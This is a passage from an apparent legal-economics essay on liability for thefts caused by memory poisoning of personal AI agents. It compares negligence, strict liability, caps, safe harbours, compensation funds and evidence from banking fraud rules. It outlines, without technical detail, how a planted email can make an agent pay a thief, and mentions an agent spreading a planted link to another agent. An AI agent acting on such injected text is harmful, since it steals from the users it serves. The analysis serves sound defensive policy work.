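The vendor holds most of this evidence. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and sometimes the sources behind an answer, including connected emails. But the summary can omit details, and the list of sources may be incomplete. The improved version of memory also updates continually. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

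A tenant who discovers the false details should therefore take screenshots of the entry and its source before deleting it, keep the email, and ask the vendor in writing to preserve its logs. OpenAI may keep some deleted files longer when security or legal obligations require it, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. European and British users can also request a copy of their personal data and any available information about its source, normally within a month, but this helps only if the vendor recorded the source.

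Keeping logs longer reduces privacy. A complete log of what the agent read would duplicate much of the tenant's mailbox, including messages from people who never agreed to use the agent, and data protection law limits how long a company may keep such material. A vendor could store a digital fingerprint, rather than the text, of each email that changed the agent's memory. The tenant could then prove that a message still in the inbox was the one the agent read.

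American federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party destroyed it to keep it from the other side, so routine deletion before anyone complained wouldn't qualify. Yao would go further and require tamper-evident logs of prompts, tool use, approvals and permissions. Missing or selective logs would count as evidence of a defective design and could shift the burden of proof to the company that controlled them, much as withholding evidence does in EU product liability cases.

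### Proposals for tracing responsibility

Hu and colleagues want records detailed enough to calculate each party's share of responsibility. They define a party's contribution as the probability of the harm as events unfolded, minus its probability without that party's relevant decisions. Suppose reruns of the rent case end in theft 90% of the time. The rate drops to 30% if the memory records its sources and to 60% if the connector keeps the forgery warning. It drops only to 80% if confirmations stay on, because the tenant might approve the payment anyway. The contributions are then 60, 30 and 10 percentage points, which matches the court's split.

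The proposal counts a contribution only if the party should have foreseen the harm. It assigns any remaining responsibility to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap. Like a single rerun, it would give both makers a score of zero if two add-ons had each delivered the false details, because removing either one would change nothing. A court's percentages also reflect how blameworthy each party was, which no rerun can measure. When Hu and colleagues apply their method to a web-browsing agent, they name the parties responsible for particular warning signs but don't calculate percentages.

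*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of which company controls each layer of an AI system, so that the company controlling a layer is liable when that layer fails. The register would help the tenant find the connector's maker, but it would be less useful in deciding who should pay when a warning is lost between the connector and the memory.

Tracing responsibility gets harder when agents delegate tasks to other agents, as when the tenant's agent passes the rent payment to a second company's payment agent. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) expect courts to avoid dividing liability by contribution, which is hard to estimate, and to impose joint and several liability when they can't separate the causes. They recommend that suppliers settle the division by contract and suggest using agent IDs to track and sanction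 agents that misbehave. They also warn that whoever delegates a task can be liable for choosing an unsuitable agent or failing to supervise it. Much of their analysis rests on hypothetical cases because they wrote before such systems were in wide use.

The duty to supervise could count against the tenant, who may legally be the one delegating. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if the developer's design prevents users from seeing what the secondary agents do, the developer can't blame the user for failing to step in. A tenant who never knew a second agent existed could rely on that argument, but one who picked the payment agent from a list would have a weaker case.

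## How each liability rule changes what vendors spend on security

Vendors decide how much to spend on security long before a theft, based partly on how much of the loss they expect courts to make them pay afterward.

### The accident model

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The economist Steven Shavell later put the idea into a simple model. A company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of harm, and the harm costs L. The best amount of care minimises

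x + p(x)L

Beyond the socially optimal level of care, another dollar spent on care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. But a company minimises its own costs, which are its spending on care (x) plus whatever part of the harm the law makes it pay. A liability rule works well if it leads the company to choose the socially optimal level of care.

In the earlier Hand formula example, thieves take $12 million a year from 4,000 of a vendor's million users. A basic defence costing $2 million would prevent $9 million of that, and an extra one costing another $4 million would prevent a further $1.5 million. The vendor's spending and the victims' losses together come to $12 million with no defence, $5 million with the basic one and $7.5 million with both, so the basic defence alone is best overall. What the vendor itself pays depends on the rule (in millions of dollars a year):

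| Rule | No defence | Basic defence | Both defences | Vendor's cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 2 | 6 | No defence |
| Negligence | 12 | 2 | 6 | Basic defence |
| Strict liability | 12 | 5 | 7.5 | Basic defence |
| $100 cap per victim | 0.4 | 2.1 | 6.05 | No defence |

These figures assume that every victim claims and that courts applying negligence require only the basic defence.

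The $100 cap has almost the same effect as no liability. The basic defence would save the vendor only $0.3 million in compensation, so the vendor wouldn't spend $2 million on it. The cap would have to be about $667 for the defence to pay for itself, and the $240 that OpenAI would owe a subscriber on its $20 plan is well below that.

Negligence and strict liability lead the vendor to adopt the same defence here. Under negligence, though, users bear the remaining $3 million in losses, so the vendor has less reason to look for better defences. Suppose its engineers discover a $0.5 million measure that would halve the remaining thefts. The vendor would gain $1 million by adopting it under strict liability, but nothing under negligence unless a court was likely to learn of the measure and find the vendor careless for not using it.

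A negligence rule also depends on good records. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) modelled AI systems that act as doctors. Liability for the system's errors worked as standard theory predicts if the medical record separated those errors from the patient's failure to follow instructions. If the record doesn't separate them well enough, the payments that give the AI's maker a reason to be careful also insure patients against their own carelessness. Chan adds that developers can design the record with future lawsuits in mind. The vendor of a personal agent can do the same, because it decides whether the agent's memory stores the source of each entry. A vendor that expects a detailed log to prove its carelessness has a reason to record less, unless courts hold missing logs against it.

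### When few victims claim

Most victims of memory poisoning probably won't claim. Some will never learn what happened, and others won't pursue $3,000 through arbitration. If only 5% claim, strict liability costs a vendor with no defence $0.6 million a year instead of $12 million. The basic defence would then save the vendor $0.45 million a year, less than it costs, so the vendor wouldn't buy it. The vendor would buy it only if at least 22% of victims claimed.

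Negligence needs a slightly lower share, about 17%, because the basic defence ends the vendor's liability instead of cutting it by three quarters. But victims must also prove carelessness, so fewer of those who claim would win. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests easing that burden of proof. If victims showed that the agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the court would presume the developer liable unless the developer proved otherwise.

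Larger awards can also make up for missing claims. If 5% of victims claim, each would have to receive 20 times the loss, or $60,000, for the vendor to pay the full $12 million. Tripling the award, as New Jersey's consumer statute does, isn't enough in this example. Class actions would do more, where the vendor's terms allow them. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general". Such suits work best for large losses or large groups, rather than for a single stolen rent payment.

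### Users who can also take care

The basic model treats the vendor as the only party who can prevent the theft. Suppose that users could prevent another $1 million of the remaining $3 million by reading confirmation requests properly, and that this would take time worth $0.5 million. It would be worth doing, but users would have less reason to bother if the vendor always refunded everything. Comparative fault restores some of that reason by reducing the refund of a user who ignored a clear request. The trouble of being robbed also gives users a reason to be careful, since a refund that arrives weeks later doesn't help them pay their rent on time.

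De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, studied how to balance care by an AI system's developer with care by its user. In their model, a professional such as a doctor decides whether to act on the system's recommendation. The developer can pay to make the system more accurate, but the professional can't see how much it spent. The professional can pay to check the output, which reveals only some errors. Making the professional liable encourages checking, while making the developer liable encourages spending on accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues found that the professional should be liable only where getting them to check is essential, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough to use without checking.

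They also found that people who are better at checking can end up with a less accurate system, because the developer may invest less in it. The model concerns honest errors rather than attacks, but its reasoning fits the rent case. Making the tenant liable does very little to increase checking if the confirmation request doesn't show the new account. If the request shows where the account number came from, there is a stronger argument for leaving part of the loss with a careless tenant.

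Calabresi's test was to put the loss on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. Haykel thinks this will often be the developer, who controls the design and safety measures, while users usually lack both the expertise and the control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes current law for exposing the person who approves an agent's last step to liability, but not the designer of the memory that caused the error. Where several parties could each reduce the harm, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to do too little to prevent it.

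### Users who cannot see the security they buy

In theory, the market could solve the problem without liability. The thefts cost the average user $12 a year with no defence and $3 with the basic one. Users who knew this would pay up to $9 more for the safer agent. The defence costs $2 per user, so a vendor would add it to make a profit.

Users don't know how often thieves rob each vendor's customers, because nobody publishes the figures. A vendor that spends the $2 on security has to charge more for a product that looks the same as its rival's. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) describes the result for software in general, where buyers of many devices don't appreciate the security risks, the American legal system can't make vendors liable for the losses, and consumers bear the harm.

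Kim (2007), in *Essays on Software Market*, shows that the effect of vendor liability depends on whether customers correctly estimate their losses. In the model, one dominant vendor chooses how much security to provide. Each improvement reduces customers' losses by less than the last and costs more to provide. When customers estimate their losses correctly, making the vendor liable doesn't always improve security and can even reduce it. These customers already pay less for risky software, so the vendor bears part of the loss through a lower price. When customers underestimate the danger, liability improves security and leaves them better off overall. Kim had businesses in mind as the informed customers, but users of personal agents look much more like the customers who underestimate the danger.

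The published version of this work, Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay's *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011), adds that the effect of liability depends heavily on how much losses vary between customers. Losses from compromised personal agents vary a great deal, since a thief can take far more from some users than from others. Kim and colleagues also found that releasing patches can improve security whatever the pattern of losses, as long as the patches are cheap to make or install.

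A vendor could advertise its security by promising to refund every theft. This would cost $3 per user with the basic defence and $12 without it, so the promise would be believable because a careless vendor couldn't afford to copy it. Kim's dissertation offers one reason why such promises are rare. A monopolist gains nothing by sharing its customers' risk if they understand that risk. A new company whose product is no better than the established company's may gain, because the promise makes the two products less alike and reduces price competition. Personal agents have competing vendors, so one of them might offer a refund guarantee.

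### When liability makes software dearer

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) makes the best-known argument against holding vendors liable for users' losses. The paper compares this liability with making the vendor pay users' costs of installing patches and with setting a minimum security standard. In its model, patching is a nuisance, and users who skip it endanger everyone else, much as an infected computer spreads a worm.

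Liability for losses did not make society better off in the short run, when the vendor couldn't change its product. In the long run it could raise both security and welfare, but only if zero-day attacks, which arrive before the vendor has a fix, were rare enough. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, August's summary of the work, explains that a liable vendor tends to limit its exposure by setting prices that restrict how many people use the software, so people who would have benefited go without it. Where zero-day attacks were rare, security standards could be the best policy. Where they were common and patching wasn't too expensive, the best policy was for the vendor to pay part of the patching costs.

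Memory poisoning resembles the case in which August and Tunca found liability for losses ineffective, because nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. But their model fits personal agents poorly in two ways. A vendor that runs the agent in the cloud installs the patches itself, so there is no patching cost to share. And a poisoned agent mainly harms its own user, although the danger can spread, as it did when an agent in *Agents of Chaos* passed its planted link to another agent.

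The effect on price also looks small at the assumed rate of theft. Strict liability and the basic defence together would cost $5 per user per year, about 2% of a $240 subscription. Few subscribers would leave over that. On a free plan, the vendor would have no subscription revenue to cover the $5 and might well withdraw bank access.

Patching still matters for people who run OpenClaw at home. For software that customers have to update themselves, *Security Patch Management* found that sharing the cost of patching could lead the vendor and the customer to the schedule that is best for society. Liability alone could do this only if their schedules already matched. Cost sharing is therefore probably a better remedy than a lawsuit for an insecure default setting that a free update would fix.

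### Attackers who adapt

Thieves adapt to defences, so the basic defence may prevent fewer thefts than its tests suggest. But at $3,000 per theft, it only has to prevent 667 thefts a year to pay for itself, and the example assumes it prevents 3,000. Some thieves will move to another vendor's users, however, and the losses there will offset part of the saving.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treat the problem as a race. The defender first chooses how quickly it will find weaknesses (m) and how quickly it will repair a successful attack (μ). The attacker observes this and decides how hard to search. Searching stops being worthwhile when

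mμ ≥ vr/c

where v is the attacker's gain for each unit of time that the attack keeps working, r is how quickly a given effort finds a weakness, and c is the cost of that effort. Falling short of the threshold is expensive. If mμ is a quarter of vr/c, the attacker wins half the races, and at 81% the attacker still wins one in ten.

A vendor may still choose not to deter thieves entirely. If repair speed is fixed, full deterrence is worthwhile for the vendor only if faster detection costs less than a limit proportional to the vendor's own loss. A $100 liability cap on a $3,000 theft cuts both that loss and the limit to a thirtieth. A vendor that would have deterred thieves entirely under full liability might therefore rationally tolerate them under the cap.

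Majumdar and Chavan tested the model with numerical experiments, not data on real attackers. The model also assumes that losses build up for as long as an attack lasts, which fits an agent that leaks mail every day better than one that sends the rent to a thief in a single payment. Still, finding a planted belief before the rent is due counts as fast repair. Their other results suggest why some thefts will always remain. If the set of possible attacks keeps growing, defenders can eventually block each attack without ever having blocked all of them at once.

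### Vendors that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. For example, a start-up with $500,000 might face a 10% chance each year of an attack that empties 4,000 users' accounts of $12 million. A defence costing $300,000 would halve that chance and so prevent $600,000 of expected losses. But the start-up can lose only its $500,000, so the defence is worth $25,000 to its owners. Even under strict liability with no cap and a claim from every victim, they would have no financial reason to buy it.

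Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some of the harm. An insurer that would have to pay the whole $12 million should lower the start-up's premium by about $600,000 if the start-up installs the defence. This works only if the insurer can tell a good defence from a bad one.

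A court could also hold the larger company that trained the model liable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing companies. Any of them can pay for safety training, and accidents become rarer as the amount of training data grows. Training paid for by the developer helps every company, but the developer bargains with each over fees and keeps only part of the benefit, so it may spend too little. For example, suppose $2 million of extra training would save four vendors $1 million each. If the developer could recover only 40% of that $4 million through higher fees, it would receive $1.6 million and skip the training.

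Moving some of the vendors' existing liability to the developer wouldn't improve safety in this model, because the developer would charge higher fees to cover it. New liability encourages safety by making accidents more expensive, but it also discourages investment by making the whole business less profitable. Safety improves if the extra training can prevent most of the added cost.

Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors rather than theft, and it assumes that companies never go bankrupt. When a start-up is insolvent, moving liability to the developer does change the outcome, because the developer then faces losses that nobody would otherwise have paid. The developer might respond by refusing to supply start-ups whose security is poor, which could do more good than suing a start-up that has no money.

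### How much power the agent gets

Vendors decide what the agent may do unasked as well as how much to spend on defences. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) includes this decision in its model. The manufacturer chooses how many situations the AI handles without a human, and the human may not be paying attention when needed.

Shavell showed that strict liability and negligence differ most in how they affect the amount of a risky activity a company does. Suppose that the vendor has the basic defence, and that $2.5 million of the remaining $3 million in yearly thefts happen because agents can pay new accounts automatically. Users value this feature at $2 million a year and pay that much extra for it. Under negligence, a vendor that has taken reasonable care keeps the $2 million, and its users bear the losses from theft. Under strict liability,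 the vendor would have to cover those losses and would lose $0.5 million a year on the feature, so it would switch the feature off or charge more. A court could rule that offering the feature was itself careless, but courts usually ask how carefully a company did something and seldom whether it should have done less of it.

The cap encourages vendors to build more powerful agents for the same reason. With compensation limited to $100 per victim, the feature adds about $83,000 in liability for 833 victims and earns $2 million.

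### Strict liability, safe harbours and compensation funds

Reformers have proposed uncapped strict liability, a safe harbour and a no-fault fund. A safe harbour protects companies from liability if they meet set conditions, such as passing a security audit. A no-fault fund collects money from the industry and compensates victims regardless of who was careless. In the table, the audit requires the basic defence and costs $0.2 million. The funds cover ten identical vendors with a million users each and pay every victim in full. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year for one vendor.

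| Proposal | Vendor's cost with no defence | With the basic defence | Vendor buys it | Loss left with its users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every victim claims | 12 | 5 | Yes | 0 |
| Strict liability, 5% claim | 0.6 | 2.15 | No | 11.4 |
| Safe harbour, strict liability outside it | 12 | 2.2 | Yes | 3 |
| Safe harbour, $100 cap outside it | 0.4 | 2.2 | No | 11.6 |
| Fund with an equal levy | 12 | 13.1 | No | 0 |
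| Fund with a levy based on each vendor's own losses | 12 | 5 | Yes | 0 |

A safe harbour attracts vendors only if they would face substantial liability without it. When a vendor's terms already cap its liability at $100 per victim, immunity is worth at most $0.4 million, so the vendor has no financial reason to spend $2.2 million to get it. Legislators who want a safe harbour to encourage audits would therefore have to restrict these caps first.

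The audit also has to be good. Under the May 2025 version of California's SB 813, as Haykel describes it, private organisations would certify AI developers after an audit, and certified developers would gain a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Haykel fears that these organisations would compete for developers' business by being lenient. An audit can also go out of date within months, and the state's attorney general might lack the expertise to notice. If the auditor accepted a cheap checklist that stopped hardly any attacks, the vendor would have full immunity and its users would still lose nearly $12 million.

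Even if it worked perfectly, SB 813 would help the vendor more in the medicine case than in the rent case, because stolen rent is a purely financial loss. The federal RISE Act, introduced in 2025, is less relevant because it would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish detailed documentation.

Haykel prefers narrower protection. For example, a certified vendor's liability might be capped at a fixed sum. If the cap were $1,000 per victim, a vendor with the basic defence would pay a total of $3 million a year, plus the audit, and each victim would recover a third of the loss. Another version would protect the vendor from claims by its own customers but not by outsiders, on the theory that customers chose the product. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) also treats people who voluntarily rely on an agent separately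 from outsiders. Protecting vendors from customers' claims would be close to useless for memory poisoning, since the main victim is the customer, who can't see the risk.

The no-fault fund compensates victims best but can weaken security. If all ten vendors pay an equal levy, a vendor that buys the basic defence reduces the fund's costs by $9 million but gets back only a tenth of that, $0.9 million. Every vendor would be better off if all ten bought the defence, but none gains by buying it alone. Basing each vendor's levy on its own users' losses fixes this. Such a levy might encourage security spending more than strict liability in court does, because many victims who would never sue would file a simple claim. If 60% of victims applied, the defence would save the vendor $5.4 million.

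Setting that levy requires data that hardly anyone has. Haykel proposes a national system for reporting incidents, and a pilot fund for unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount by financial agents. If joining were voluntary, the safest vendors might stay out to avoid subsidising the others. The fund would also need a way to catch a user who sends $3,000 to a friend and blames the agent. Haykel points to the American oil spill fund as a possible compromise, because it can pay victims quickly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

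Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would use no-fault compensation for physical injuries only. Manufacturers and deployers would pay scheduled benefits, as employers do for injuries at work, and victims would give up their tort claims. Logue rejects this for financial AI because its remaining risk is market risk, which hits everyone at once and nobody can insure. A theft of rent is closer to what he calls an execution failure, for which he would keep strict liability. Under this plan, the user with the false medicine schedule would apply to a compensation scheme, and the tenant would sue.

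A writer in Lawfare argues that existing negligence and product liability rules could handle AI agents with targeted adjustments. The figures give that view some support, because negligence already leads the vendor to adopt the basic defence once enough victims claim and the cap is high enough. Getting more victims to claim and raising the cap might therefore achieve most of what a new system would.

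### Slower products, open source and withdrawn features

Strict liability with the basic defence would not make a vendor with a million subscribers delay its launch, though vendors can fairly object that a delay would be expensive for users. If an agent saves each user time worth $100 a year, a six-month delay costs a million users $50 million, far more than a year of thefts. But at $240 per subscriber a year, the same delay would cost the vendor $120 million in revenue, compared with $5 million a year for the liability.

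The objection is stronger when nobody knows the numbers. A flaw that let thieves rob a tenth of the users at once would cost $300 million, and a cautious vendor might wait until it could rule out such a flaw or insure against the loss. Tsoy similarly finds that very strict safety requirements could slow the adoption of AI or drive the model's developer out of the market.

Liability may also change who builds the agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care could lead rich companies such as OpenAI and Google to avoid building them. Companies with fewer resources would then supply less reliable ones. For financial agents, that would mean weaker security and less money to compensate victims. Compulsory insurance would reduce this danger but would also keep out some honest small firms.

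Open-source developers have the best case for an exemption. OpenClaw's foundation charges users nothing, so it can't spread the cost of thefts across subscriptions, and volunteers might stop publishing code that could bankrupt them. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) treats whether to cover open-source software as one of the basic choices in any liability regime. The European exemption for free code leaves liability with companies that can charge for the risk and pay for fixes, but it also gives a commercial vendor a reason to move its riskiest features into a free project it sponsors.

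Under strict liability, vendors would also remove features that are worth less to users than the losses from the thefts they allow, but users as a group would be better off without those features. The danger is that vendors could also remove worthwhile features because they can't charge for the full benefit. A disabled user on a free plan may depend on automatic payments far more than the average subscriber does, but the vendor would have to pay for the thefts without being paid for that benefit.

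## Evidence from earlier shifts of liability and from insurers

Nobody has yet measured how vendors of personal agents respond to liability, because no court or legislature has clearly imposed it on them. Better evidence comes from banks, shops and other businesses that had to start paying for crimes committed by strangers. It broadly supports the theory that whoever bears the losses takes more care, but the effects are often small, and criminals tend to move to whatever the new rule doesn't cover.

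### Disputed cash-machine withdrawals

In 1980 Dorothy Judd told a New York court that she had been at work when someone withdrew $800 from her Citibank account. Citibank's printouts showed that the machine had accepted her card and PIN, but the judge believed Judd. American law has since kept the burden of proof in such disputes on the bank. British customers had no such protection in the 1980s. Their banks insisted that the machines couldn't be wrong and that customers who complained must be lying, mistaken or victims of theft by a relative.

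*Why Cryptosystems Fail*, a 1993 survey by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, found that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures, not from technical attacks on the codes. Anderson was also an expert witness when 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds. His *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015) lists some of the banks' design mistakes, such as printing the full account number on receipts. A thief could watch someone type a PIN, pick up the discarded receipt and forge a card.

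The banks later admitted an error rate of one in 34,000, which meant about 30,000 errors a year on a billion withdrawals. Some led to criminal charges. Philip De Mott, a taxi driver in Great Yarmouth, was accused of stealing £50 from a colleague through a cash machine. The bank claimed its systems were secure but backed down when the defence demanded the evidence, and the case collapsed.

In a later essay Anderson concluded that American banks had spent less on security than European banks but spent it more effectively, and suffered less fraud. British banks could blame the customer, so they had little reason to look for their own mistakes. This explanation is persuasive, but it relies on comparing a few countries that differed in many other ways, and there are no matched fraud figures from before and after a change in the liability rule. Banks that could dismiss complaints also had no reason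 to count them properly.

### Chip cards in American shops

The 2015 change in American card rules left much better data. Until then, the bank that issued a card generally bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. From 1 October 2015, the shop had to pay if the real card had a chip and the shop had no terminal to read it. The bank still paid if both it and the shop had chip technology, or if neither did. Petrol stations had until October 2020.

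Shops responded gradually. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, chip payments made up less than 5% of in-person debit and credit card spending in 2015 and nearly 90% in 2022. The effect on fraud depended on which network processed the payment.

| Debit card fraud, in cents per $100 spent in person | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks | 9.0 | 9.1 |
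| Counterfeit cards, networks that traditionally use PINs | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Lost or stolen cards, networks that traditionally use PINs | 1.1 | 1.6 |

On the larger networks, counterfeit fraud fell to 6.6 cents per $100 by 2017 and then rose again. The Kansas City Fed suspects that the rise came from skimming, in which criminals copy a card's magnetic stripe. They can then make a counterfeit with a deliberately damaged chip, so that the terminal reads the stripe instead. A chip also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen card unless the shop asks for a PIN, and the larger networks mostly didn't require one. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021.

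Early figures looked much better. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016) reports a one-year fall in counterfeit fraud at retailers that had finished or nearly finished installing chip terminals. The figure excludes retailers that were further behind, where counterfeiters would have had reason to go instead.

The rule moved losses to merchants, who bore a significantly higher share after the change (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas 2018). By 2021, in-person debit fraud on the larger networks cost merchants 7.9 cents per $100, issuers 4.3 cents and cardholders 2.5 cents. Cardholders were losing more than before, although no rule protecting them had changed. The cause is unknown, but issuers may have become stricter about refunds, or customers slower to report fraud. A user of a personal agent might reasonably worry that a dispute between a bank and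 a vendor would also leave the user with more of the loss.

In many countries, the change to chip cards pushed criminals towards online fraud. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found no such surge there. On the larger networks, the online fraud rate for debit cards rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 in the two years before the change, and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it. One possible reason is that American shops had already adopted fairly advanced defences against online fraud. Another is that in-person fraud was still easy enough that criminals had little need to move online.

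Online losses grew anyway, because people spent more online. Hayashi's figures imply that losses on those networks rose from about $0.5 billion in 2011 to more than $3 billion in 2021. Merchants usually bear these losses, but they can pass them to the issuer by using 3D Secure, an extra identity check at checkout. American merchants have adopted it less widely than those in Europe or Australia. Some presumably fear losing customers at checkout more than fraud, and an agent vendor might feel the same about asking users to confirm actions.

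### Telling people about data breaches

Breach-notification laws shift much less of the loss onto companies. Before California's law took effect in 2003, an American company that lost customers' data could often keep the breach secret. By the end of 2009, 45 states required companies to tell the people affected. The company has to pay for the letters and call centres and may lose customers, but the victim still bears most of the harm. Supporters hoped companies would improve their security to avoid embarrassment, and that people who received a letter would protect their accounts.

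*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. States passed the laws at different times, so the study compared identity theft complaints made to the FTC from each state, every six months from 2002 to 2009, controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

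The main weakness is that the data come from victims' complaints. A letter about a breach might prompt someone to notice and report a theft they would otherwise have missed, which would hide part of the benefit. Counting breaches instead would be worse, since companies report more of them once the law requires it. Romanosky and colleagues also couldn't easily tell whether companies or consumers had become more careful.

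Later work suggests that it matters who is notified. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2024), compared different kinds of state law and found that requiring companies to notify a state regulator cut identity-theft reports by about 10%. Basic disclosure to consumers and letting victims sue each had little effect. Vaaler, in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* (2023), is more pessimistic and gives several reasons why the laws might fail, including that companies may accept the risk and buy insurance instead of improving their security.

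### Refunds for British scam victims

Britain's scheme for scam victims comes closest to making a company pay for a crime it didn't commit. Before October 2024, most large banks followed a voluntary code on refunds. In 2023, signatories refunded 68% of their customers' scam losses, while other banks refunded 17%. Refunds within the scheme are now compulsory, and the bank that received the payment covers half the cost. Receiving banks had rarely paid anything before.

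The Payment Systems Regulator's latest figures (2026) cover the scheme's first 18 months, up to March 2026. Victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims the scheme covered. Banks rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer hadn't taken enough care.

The regulator also commissioned a study of whether the scheme prevented scams. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that the value of scam payments was 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks' extra costs, mostly for prevention and handling claims, were £44 million to £56 million a year.

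The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group, and Frontier Economics relies instead on how the fall varied between banks. The five banks that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This is what one would expect if the rule worked, because the first group had the most to lose under it. But banks with unusually bad figures in one year tend to have better ones later anyway, and the worst performers had the most room to improve. Banks also said in interviews that the rule had prompted or accelerated their new controls, which makes the case that it worked somewhat stronger.

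Some of the crime may have moved to international payments, which the scheme doesn't cover. Scam losses on those payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the scheme caused all of that rise, its yearly net benefit falls to between minus £4 million and plus £8 million, even after Frontier Economics adds an allowance for scams that victims haven't reported yet.

The banks dispute the fall. Their trade body, UK Finance (2026), says that scam losses rose by 19% in 2025. It counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while the evaluation counts it when the payment was made. Counting by payment date is better for judging a rule that started on a particular day, but it misses investment and romance scams that victims take a year or more to discover.

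Newer figures support the banks' view. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that scam losses were 22% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and cases rose 25%. Slow reporting can't explain much of the rise in cases, because about 69% of cases were purchase scams, and people soon notice when something they bought doesn't arrive. The figures include some payments outside the scheme, but the early fall may still not have lasted. It is also possible that scams would have grown even faster without the rule.

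A common objection to refunds is that they make people careless. There is little sign of that so far, but the evidence is weak because only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme in January 2025. Banks also complain that they pay for a problem that starts elsewhere. According to Business Quarter, 58% of cases began on online platforms and 16% on telecoms networks, and neither the platforms nor the networks have to contribute to refunds.

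### Singapore's fixed order

Singapore does make telecoms companies pay. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, covers phishing, in which a victim enters account details on a fake website and a criminal uses them to take money. It assigns the whole loss to the first party on a list that failed in one of its duties:

1. The bank pays if, for example, it didn't send real-time alerts, provide a way to freeze the account at any hour, or impose a 12-hour wait on risky transactions after someone activates a new security token.
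2. If the bank met its duties, the telecoms company pays if it didn't filter out known phishing links or block text messages from unauthorised senders.
3. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

Under the framework, nobody has to argue about what percentage of a loss each party should bear, and each company knows in advance what it must do. But a careful customer can lose everything to a criminal who gets past companies that followed the rules. The framework also excludes malware and payments that the victim authorised, so it probably wouldn't help someone whose agent was poisoned.

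A version for personal agents would need a different order. The vendor should probably come first, because it controls the memory. It would pay the tenant's $3,000 if the agent didn't record where the new bank details came from or didn't ask before paying an unfamiliar account. Next would come the maker of the mail connector, if it dropped a forgery warning, and then the bank, if it didn't check the payee's name. The tenant would bear the loss only if all three had done their jobs. The model developer is hard to place because resisting hostile text isn't a duty that a company can simply meet or breach.

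One argument for making the bank liable first instead is that it holds the money and already handles refunds, so the tenant would be paid sooner. The bank could then recover the loss from the vendor. But under an all-or-nothing order, the first party in line pays even when a later one was more careless. If banks were usually liable first, vendors would have less reason to fix the memory unless banks could reliably recover the money from them.

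### How insurance affects security

An insurer can charge less to a vendor with good defences and can require particular defences as a condition of cover. It can also exclude a risk, which leaves the vendor to pay for any resulting losses.

In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed. The case gives other companies a good reason to install the security measures they claim to have, but it also shows that a victim can lose a source of compensation when it is needed.

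Insurers can learn which defences work for cars or house fires from decades of claims. There are hardly any claims for memory poisoning, so many insurers would rather exclude the risk than guess.

### The generative-AI exclusions

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard generative-AI exclusions to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry, wrote three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third is for policies that cover a company's products and completed work. All three are optional. Verisk defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content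 or responses, which is easily wide enough to include a personal agent.

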